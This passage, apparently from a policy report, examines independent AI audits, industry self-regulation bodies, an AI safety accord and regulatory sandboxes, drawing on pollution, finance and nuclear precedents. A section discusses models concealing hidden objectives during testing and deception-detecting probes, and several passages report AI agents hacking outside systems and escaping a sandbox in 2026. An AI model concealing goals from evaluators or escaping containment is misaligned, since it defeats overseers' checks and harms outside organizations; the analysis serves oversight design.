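Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, fine particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the old errors came mainly from incentives rather than a lack of skill. Factories audited under the new rules also cut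 their pollution, and the dirtiest cut the most.

### From chimneys to models

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, two features that the Gujarat experiment removed. The law also provides for no repeat checks. The experiment is therefore a serious warning about the design of the Illinois audit. It does not show which reform would help most, because the researchers simultaneously changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked.

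Random assignment is useful when there are many competent auditors. A frontier developer may have only a handful of possible verifiers, some of which already work for it or employ its former staff, so choosing among them at random would change little. Paying verifiers from a central fund does not require a large market, so it would probably transfer better to AI.

A bigger difference is that a second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney to check whether the first team told the truth. No comparable instrument measures the risk that a model will escape its developer's control, and an evaluator who repeats a poor test will get the same poor result. But a second team could check the parts of an AI audit that do have a right answer, such as whether the developer tested the version it later released and whether its logs match its report. Random checks of such facts would be cheap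 and would give auditors a reason to be careful.

Gujarat's regulator also had an emissions limit and could punish factories when an honest reading showed they had broken it. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, but its law sets no limit on risk. An honest audit might therefore find that a developer had faithfully followed a framework with a dangerous gap.

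### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have begun to arrange outside checks before any law requires them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before deployment. Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to build a full evaluation practice.

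An evaluator inside the company can read unpublished results or ask an engineer why a test changed. A verifier who visits once a year would probably miss both. But the company chooses the evaluators and can withdraw its invitation, and disputes have already begun over what they may publish. Short deadlines and limited information may also weaken their findings.

Like resident government examiners, embedded evaluators may come to adopt the company's point of view. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who fear a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers share friends, careers and assumptions about which risks are serious. Recruiting accident investigators, bank auditors or others from outside the field would help, although they would need time to learn how frontier models work.

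A developer may have a good reason to withhold a finding from a published report, for example if it describes a way around a safeguard. But when the developer alone decides what to remove, readers cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the developer. A public body with the right to read the full report could check whether the redactions were justified and whether the hidden evidence supported the evaluators' conclusions.

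### What behaviour can prove

Even an honest verifier with good access may be asked a question that its tests cannot answer. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly want evidence that models lack dangerous properties such as hidden objectives, while most evaluations only observe what a model does.

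Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a model has an objective that it conceals during tests. If the concealment is perfect, the model will behave in the tests exactly like one with no such objective:

P(test results | concealed objective) = P(test results | no hidden objective)

If a model could conceal a hidden objective perfectly, it would be as likely to pass a verifier's tests as a model without one. By Bayes' rule, even a thousand passes would then give the verifier no more reason to believe that the model has no hidden objective. Real concealment would be imperfect, so tests still provide some evidence, but they provide less as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

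Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and that they can measure bias or how well a system copes with unusual inputs. But it is difficult for a verifier to use these tests to rule something out.

Seth and Sankarapu call the mismatch between evidence and claims the "audit gap". For each law, they compare *A*, the level of access needed to support the claims it covers, with *V*, the level that independent evaluators can normally get. The five levels, from lowest to highest, are observing behaviour, reading documents, partial access to a model's internals, full access to them, and having evaluators embedded by the state. A gap exists wherever *V* is lower than *A*. California's SB 53 receives the worst rating of the seven legal and policy instruments they discuss most closely.

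That rating rests on a broad reading of SB 53. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law requires anyone to certify that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can satisfy a law even if nobody can verify the underlying safety claim. Their warning applies more directly to the FRONTIER AI Act, under which IVOs would have to verify that developers are mitigating catastrophic risks.

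One response is to give verifiers deeper access to models. They could then use linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes detected 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, teams with interpretability tools, which examine how a model works inside, were better at finding a hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. However, the extra data may have helped as much as the tools.

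The error rates for probes are impressive but would still produce many false alarms in routine use. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million responses, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A verifier could still use the probe to decide which responses to examine more closely, but the absence of a flag would not prove that a model was honest. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap, and propose adding it to voluntary testing before any law requires it.

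The easier response is to claim less. If a model does nothing harmful in 300 independent test runs, a verifier can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 1%. That finding is useful, but it becomes misleading when a developer presents it as proof that the model is safe under all conditions. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want laws to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and the scope statement proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would make such limits visible to readers.

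Narrow findings would still be valuable. A verifier can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, that a safeguard worked against a certain set of attacks, or that the company ignored its own threshold. Many claims in developers' frameworks are this narrow. Verifiers have much weaker evidence when a government asks them to confirm that a model will never act against its users.

### Protection in court

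Developers who do not have to use a verifier need some other reason to pay for one. Both state schemes that create IVOs offer developers some help in lawsuits. In California, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system, so a court can consider it but does not have to find in the developer's favour.

Connecticut's more detailed rule lets a developer use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for risks the verification covered. The developer cannot use it against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make the corrections the verifier required.

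Supporters can argue that without such a reward, careful companies would pay for checks that their competitors avoid. But rewarding developers for passing gives them a reason to look for a lenient verifier, and a jury may give an official-looking certificate more weight than a narrow test deserves. Connecticut's limits address some of these problems, but they would work better if someone other than the developer chose the verifier.

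The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection is practical, because a small testing firm could not pay for a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage, and fear of such a claim might lead it to refuse the work or write reports too vague to be useful. But the proposed immunity would also cover gross negligence. Hadfield and Clark note that credit-rating agencies had similar immunity before 2008, with no formal government oversight to make up for it. A cap on damages that does not apply to gross negligence would protect small verifiers while leaving them a financial reason to do the work properly.

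Nobody knows yet how many developers will volunteer for verification in return for protection in court. Connecticut must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, and the criteria may include how many companies took part. By then, the pilot will have run for only 15 months, which may be too short for a lawsuit to have involved a verified model.

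## Can AI developers regulate themselves through an industry body?

Outside auditors check one developer at a time, usually against a safety framework that the developer wrote. An industry body could instead write one set of rules for all its members and enforce them. In 2026, the main American proposals for such a body followed the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates US brokers.

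### How FINRA works

US law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. About 3,200 firms, with more than 600,000 brokers, belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading for the public.

Members pay for FINRA through fees that depend mainly on their revenue, staff and trading volume. Examiners review each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to cooperate. It can also fine, suspend or expel members that break its rules. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and finally to a federal court.

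The SEC, a federal agency, inspects FINRA, reviews its rules, and can overturn its penalties or remove its directors. The Constitution may require this supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body cannot use such power on its own. If Congress let a private AI body keep models off the US market, that body would probably need a public supervisor too.

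Without legislation, an AI body would have a weaker version of each arrangement:

| Feature | FINRA | AI body without new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Voluntary; a developer can leave or never join |
| Fees | A condition of staying in business | Owed under a contract, until the member leaves |
| Examinations | Right to demand documents and testimony | Only the access that members agree to give |
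| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the industry | Contractual fines or loss of membership; the developer can keep selling its models |
| Public supervision | The SEC reviews rules and penalties | No agency with power to change rules or hear appeals |

Large customers could make up for some of this. If federal agencies and banks bought models only from members, expulsion would cost a developer a lot of money. But expulsion would have little effect on a model that a company uses only internally.

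Even FINRA's legal powers have not prevented serious failures. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, a financier who was running a multibillion-dollar fraud. Staff did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates of deposit he sold fell within FINRA's mandate.

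### From a forum to a Standards Authority

AI developers have had an industry body since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes technical guidance, supports safety research and runs the agreement under which developers share information about risks. It does not inspect or penalize its members, so it is closer to a technical association than to FINRA.

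Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and test those models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This rule could cover foreign and openly released models, but less capable models would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the funding. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

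Developers would hand over their models "up to" 30 days before release, so one that did so only a week before would still comply. The tests would also depend on the developers at first, because the body would consult them on the design. Hassabis wants the body to build its own secret tests later, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the body would open before the end of the year and have a board with an independent majority. In June, the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hassabis called these events "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a public agency,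 like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the proposal, as did Trump's adviser David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation (Kahn, 2026, *Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA for AI gains momentum*). On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, but it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

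The companies went ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information reported that the three companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan, the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not explained how it would enforce its standards.

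An industry body that certifies auditors could be useful soon, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 without any public body approving the auditors. But it would let the companies that need audits influence who is qualified to carry them out.

Reliability standards for the American power grid took almost 40 years to go from voluntary to compulsory. An industry council founded in 1968 wrote the voluntary standards for power companies. Congress provided for compulsory standards in 2005, after a blackout in August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The first took effect in 2007 under the supervision of a federal energy regulator. This history casts doubt on Hassabis's claim that formal rules "could quickly follow" successful voluntary testing. It also means that the SEC is not the only federal agency that supervises a self-regulator by law, as Kahn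 suggests, so Congress could choose a supervisor that knows more about AI.

### What the six companies promised

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which also has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

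1. Robust internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to ensure that all the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
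3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The staff who operate the controls report to it, as do the auditors and evaluators, both inside and outside the company.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, Mascellino reported. The accord leaves open whether to turn the measures into law later.

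Like an Illinois auditor, the external auditor can approve a company for meeting its own standards, even if they are weak. The four layers also set no limit on acceptable risk and do not require anyone to publish findings or delay a model that fails.

Nobody has clear power to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Within each company, the board committee comes closest to being an enforcer. Its power depends on who controls the board, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes.

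Existing laws might help enforce the accord indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used this power against firms that broke their privacy promises. It could try the same argument against a developer that broke the accord, although a court might not treat the accord as a promise to consumers. California's attorney general would have a stronger case if the developer had copied the commitments into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

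The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

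The New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This illustrates the difficulty with the second layer, since an internal team can prevent such incidents only if executives cannot overrule it, or at least have to explain to the board why they overruled it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

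Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October to advance the accord. Its charter of 15 October began a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. Another of its leaders is designing the federal incident-reporting system. Stan reported that at its first meeting the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

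Clayton chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts that Clayton will probably give the six companies implicit approval to set up a self-regulatory body. Nguyen also expects the task force to consider whether the government needs legal powers over that body.

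On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines that made the accord somewhat more concrete. The next day, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed the Dumfries House Principles, a separate set of ten commitments. A British foundation drafted the principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

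### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best evidence that an industry can regulate itself. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after utility executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. That belief gave well-run companies a reason to care about badly run ones.

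INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who spend about two weeks watching people work and then help grade the plant. The reports are confidential, so plant staff can speak more freely. But INPO reveals the grades to the chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a poorly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

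Financial incentives add to the pressure on operators. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to plants, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. If a disaster at one plant causes more damage to the public than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law requires every operator in the country to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $100 million per reactor.

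The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the legal power that INPO lacks. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the two most senior executives soon left. Criticism from other nuclear companies was powerful, but this company acted on it only after the regulator had closed its plant.

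Safety improved in INPO's first decade. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period. The two bodies could also miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost completely through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had developed over several years while the NRC was inspecting the plant and INPO was reviewing it.

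### How far the nuclear comparison fits AI

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, technically skilled staff and a risk of accidents that could damage the whole industry. But nuclear utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing their methods to each other. AI developers compete for customers and staff, so they are unlikely to let a rival's engineers read their training records. Peer inspections would have to rely on retired staff or independent evaluators, who might know less about the newest systems.

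Offshore drilling faced the same obstacle, since oil companies compete and guard their technology. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recognized this in 2011 but still recommended a safety institute similar to INPO. It also warned that the industry's main lobbying group was a poor choice to lead the work. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that group anyway. The six AI companies could avoid this mistake by keeping the Standards Authority separate from their lobbying.

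It is also unclear whether AI developers are hostages of each other in Rees's sense. Within weeks of the breaches of summer 2026, Anthropic was planning a share sale that could value it at more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Investors evidently did not expect the breaches to ruin the industry. A fatal accident might change their minds, but ideally an industry body would start work before one happens.

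AI developers have no shared insurance scheme, and no American regulator has standing power to shut down an unsafe model. The June export-control order had a similar effect for a while, but Anthropic could not have avoided it by following any published rule. A threat is more useful to a self-regulator when members know what will trigger it.

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without these supports. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared participants with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It found no evidence that participants improved their environmental performance faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. During those years the programme had no outside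 inspections and no record of expelling companies that ignored the code. Responsible Care is probably a closer precedent for the Standards Authority than INPO is, unless the Authority has penalties.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors paid for these estimates until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the debt. This created a conflict of interest, because an issuer wants a high rating and can take its business to another agency.

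Regulators made the ratings more important without checking their quality. From 1975, the SEC's rules on how much capital brokers must hold used ratings from agencies it recognized, and other regulators gave ratings a similar role. Many institutions could therefore buy a complicated mortgage security simply because it had the top rating, AAA. Congress did not give the SEC clear authority to supervise the agencies until 2006, and even then barred it from regulating how they calculated ratings.

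The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Conflicts of interest were one cause of the faulty ratings. The rating agencies' models also relied on years of rising house prices and underestimated how many borrowers could default at once, so more honest analysts using the same models would still have made serious errors.

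An AI standards body would have an advantage over the rating agencies if it were the only one, because developers could not look for a more lenient body. Unless membership were compulsory, a developer could still threaten to leave, and the departure of one large member might remove a big share of the budget.

The danger is greater when governments begin to rely on a private body's judgments. If a state accepted the Standards Authority's certificate as proof that a model was safe, the certificate would gain legal value whether or not the tests were any good. Such an arrangement is hard to change later. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to some issuers, but the final law only required a study, and issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

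### Five questions about the design

Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the Hassabis plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They consider a body based on FINRA a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but identify five questions that its founders must resolve.

**Independence.** The authors compare industry funding to the payments that rating agencies received from issuers. As a safeguard, FINRA has more public members than industry representatives on its board. Yet public members can also develop conflicts of interest, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it, Kahn reported. The authors would use non-industry money to fund defining what counts as safe, while developers could pay for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because a company has more to gain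 from influencing a standard than from influencing the computers that run a test.

**National security.** Unlike the findings of FINRA's examiners, an AI industry body's findings could be national security assets. A test of a frontier model could reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for spies. It would need secure facilities and staff with security clearances. But if intelligence agencies took over too much of the work, the public would learn little about the results. In the later article, Nguyen suggests that a national laboratory could connect the two sides.

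An AI industry body may struggle to gain legitimacy. Governments in Europe and Asia may not accept standards from a body that American companies fund, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A few firms could also dominate the body, which might start with only six members. That is harder at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, which has thousands. Nguyen proposes adding hospitals, banks and public-interest groups as members, and letting them appeal to a government overseer when the body rejects their advice. Britain's AISI has offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards, which could help persuade governments outside the United States to accept them.

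Developers currently decide release by release whether to give outside testers access to their models, and they grant it under confidentiality agreements. A standards body could make access a condition of membership, which would be an improvement even without legislation. AISI had no contract guaranteeing access when Anthropic left it out of testing in September. But few people can test frontier models well, and most of them already work for developers.

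AI evaluators have no settled method for measuring how dangerous a model is, whereas a FINRA examiner can compare a broker's records with a written rule. Benchmarks also quickly become too easy, and a certificate can be out of date after the model's next update. The plan's quarterly revision of tests would help with outdated benchmarks, but it would not establish whether the tests measure danger. Public regulators and licensed verifiers face this problem too.

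### Speed, expertise and smaller rivals

Supporters of an industry body argue that it could start sooner than a public agency and change its rules faster. INPO is evidence for the first claim, since it opened within nine months of an accident. Most of the SAFE AI Act, by comparison, would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. The Standards Authority may miss the date Hassabis hoped for, but even a launch in early 2027 would be quick.

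Supporters also expect an industry body to attract better experts, because it could pay salaries that governments rarely match. This is a stronger argument for industry funding than for industry control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but those companies do not choose its commissioners. Congress could fund an AI regulator in the same way and exempt it from normal limits on government pay.

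Smaller companies worry about who will write the rules. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Established companies could favour tests that suit their own products, or safeguards that only a company with billions in revenue can afford. Rules that assume a developer can monitor every user could particularly disadvantage companies that release their models openly.

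The Hassabis plan partly addresses this objection by exempting models below the frontier and giving representatives of open-source developers a place on the board. But a small company whose model reached the frontier would face tests that its largest competitors had helped to design. FINRA reserves board seats for small firms and charges lower fees to firms with less revenue. An AI body could do the same, and could also let a company that fails a test appeal to people who do not work for its competitors.

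Antitrust law makes the most ambitious part of the plan, a joint slowdown in AI development, difficult without Congress. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Competitors can usually agree on a safety test, but an agreement to delay products or limit research could count as an illegal restraint of trade. The accord encourages the companies to meet and set standards, but a president's encouragement does not exempt them from antitrust law. An industry body could therefore begin with shared tests and inspections, but a binding slowdown would probably need a statute to permit it and a public agency to decide when it should end.

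## What do regulatory sandboxes and pilots show?

Laws and regulators are hard to change once they exist, so governments sometimes try a new arrangement on a small scale first. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test products under supervision and adapted rules for a limited time. The sandbox limits a firm's legal duties and often its number of customers. A technical sandbox, such as the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026, is instead meant to confine software.

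Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, announced the first regulatory sandbox in 2015 and accepted its first firms in November 2016. More than 50 countries have followed.

### From application to exit

A firm that applies to the FCA's sandbox must offer a genuine innovation that benefits British consumers, need the regulator's help, and have a test plan with safeguards. Utah, which has run a sandbox for AI products since 2024, has similar criteria. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires applicants to show that they have the necessary skill and money, that they can monitor the risks, and that the benefits may outweigh the risks of relaxing a rule.

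The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for healthcare products. An applicant writes a short proposal and then a long one, which outside experts review. The applicant also gives the office a demonstration version of the product to test for weaknesses.

The regulator and the firm then agree on which rules to relax. Utah can waive a rule, cap the penalties for breaking it, or give the firm time to fix a violation before any penalty. It can also sign an agreement that clarifies how a rule applies without waiving it, which may be all that some firms need. The head of the agency responsible for the rule must sign along with the AI office, and a state cannot waive federal law.

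Safeguards for users can include disclosures, insurance and limits on who may take part. Patients in Utah's medical pilots keep their right to sue, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The FCA assigns each firm a case officer, while Utah requires monthly reports and must audit participants.

An FCA test normally lasts six months. The firm then submits a final report and can apply for permanent authorization. Utah's agreements last up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice, by a year each time. At the end, a firm can ask for a change in the law. By then the regulator should know more about whether the original rule protected anyone from this kind of product and what conditions could replace it.

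A pilot of a regulatory procedure tests the regulator's own methods instead of a firm's product. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, on a scheme to assess software developers so that their medical products would need less individual review. The FDA concluded that it could not introduce the scheme without new legislation. Connecticut's trial of private verifiers is another such pilot. A plain exemption, such as the EU AI Act's for research, removes a duty without requiring anyone to report what happens next.

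### What the FCA's sandbox achieved

By July 2019, the FCA had accepted 118 of the 375 firms that had applied to its sandbox. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied whether entry helped firms raise money. It compared 56 firms before and after entry with firms that entered later. This is better than a comparison with ordinary start-ups, because the FCA eventually accepted every firm in the sample.

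The average firm raised capital in 6.1% of quarters, and entering the sandbox increased this probability by 3.1 percentage points, or about half. It also increased the amount raised over the next two years by about 15%, or $700,000. Cornelli and colleagues then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and found almost the same increase in capital. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the matched firms.

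The survival figures are the weakest of these results because the FCA picked firms it thought had good products, and some of them might have survived anyway. The 15% figure is also hard to interpret because firms raised nothing in most quarters, and the study's main method of handling these zeros makes the percentage depend on the unit of money used. Other methods also showed an increase, however.

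Evidence in Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan's *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022) suggests that the sandbox also benefited firms that did not take part.

However, raising capital is not a measure of safety. Investors might value a firm more because the regulator has checked its product, or because the product makes money at its customers' expense. Cornelli and colleagues considered it too early to measure the effect on consumers, and did not count complaints or losses. The effect on funding was also strongest for small, young firms, which investors find hard to judge, a problem the leading AI developers do not have.

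### AI sandboxes in 2026

Most AI sandboxes are too new to have produced much evidence. The comparison below draws on CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, Utah's statute, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), the law firms Ogletree and Hooper Lundy, and the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*.

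| Programme | What it offers firms | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Supervised development and testing, with guidance on the AI Act | Each country must have one by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned |
| Utah | Relief from state rules for up to three years | Several healthcare pilots; some early results |
| Texas | Testing without a state licence or registration for up to 36 months | Law in force since January 2026 |
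| UK AI Growth Lab | Advice on existing rules, starting with legal services | Launched in June 2026 |
| US SANDBOX Act | Waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years | Bill introduced in September 2025 |

The EU moved its deadline for countries to open sandboxes in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The same package delayed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will leave firms only four months to test before those duties begin, less time than one FCA test takes. Spain started early, choosing 12 systems in 2025 for a trial of the Act's requirements, and used the experience to write guidance for other companies.

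Britain's Lab became less ambitious between proposal and launch. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* consultation described "targeted regulatory modifications", but the version that opened in June only helps firms understand existing rules. Officials can learn from it where the rules are confusing, but not what would happen if a rule were different.

In Texas, the state had not yet appointed the council that is supposed to advise on the sandbox, GovTech reported in the summer.

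Utah's best-documented pilot involves Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. It covers about 190 common drugs and no controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

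Before the results came out, Doctronic said that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is a good reason to test a product on real patients before relying on its developer's numbers.

The results come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has begun an independent review. The doctors thought 31% of the chatbot's refusals were too cautious. A Doctronic founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, which would help some patients but could let more mistakes through. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried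 to mislead the chatbot.

The pilot also led Utah to change its procedure. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues first heard of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had told it earlier and called for an immediate suspension. The state refused, but its AI office set up a working group with the board, and new proposals will also go to outside evaluators. In October, Utah announced further pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

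### Rare and severe harms

Another Utah pilot, with Legion Health, shows how much a small trial can miss. A clinician reviews the first 250 renewals of psychiatric drugs before they go through, and the agreement rate must exceed 98%. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, with a threshold of 99%, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

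If none of these 1,250 renewals causes serious harm, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 400. The system could still cause up to 2,400 serious harms a year if it later handled a million renewals annually. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, made a similar point to Fortune about Doctronic. Utah addresses this by continuing to check a sample of cases after the first stages, which is reasonable when most errors affect one patient and a doctor can correct many of them.

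This answer is much weaker for frontier models. If a model gave somebody decisive help with a biological weapon once in ten million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including such a case, and by the time it was found the disaster might already have begun. Limiting the number of users would not limit the damage, because most of the victims would be outside the trial. The agent breaches of summer 2026 also affected organizations that had not agreed to be involved.

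Utah's AI office accepts a version of this argument. It is less willing to test a product when the possible harm is worse and harder to undo, and it has kept emergency care out of its pilots.

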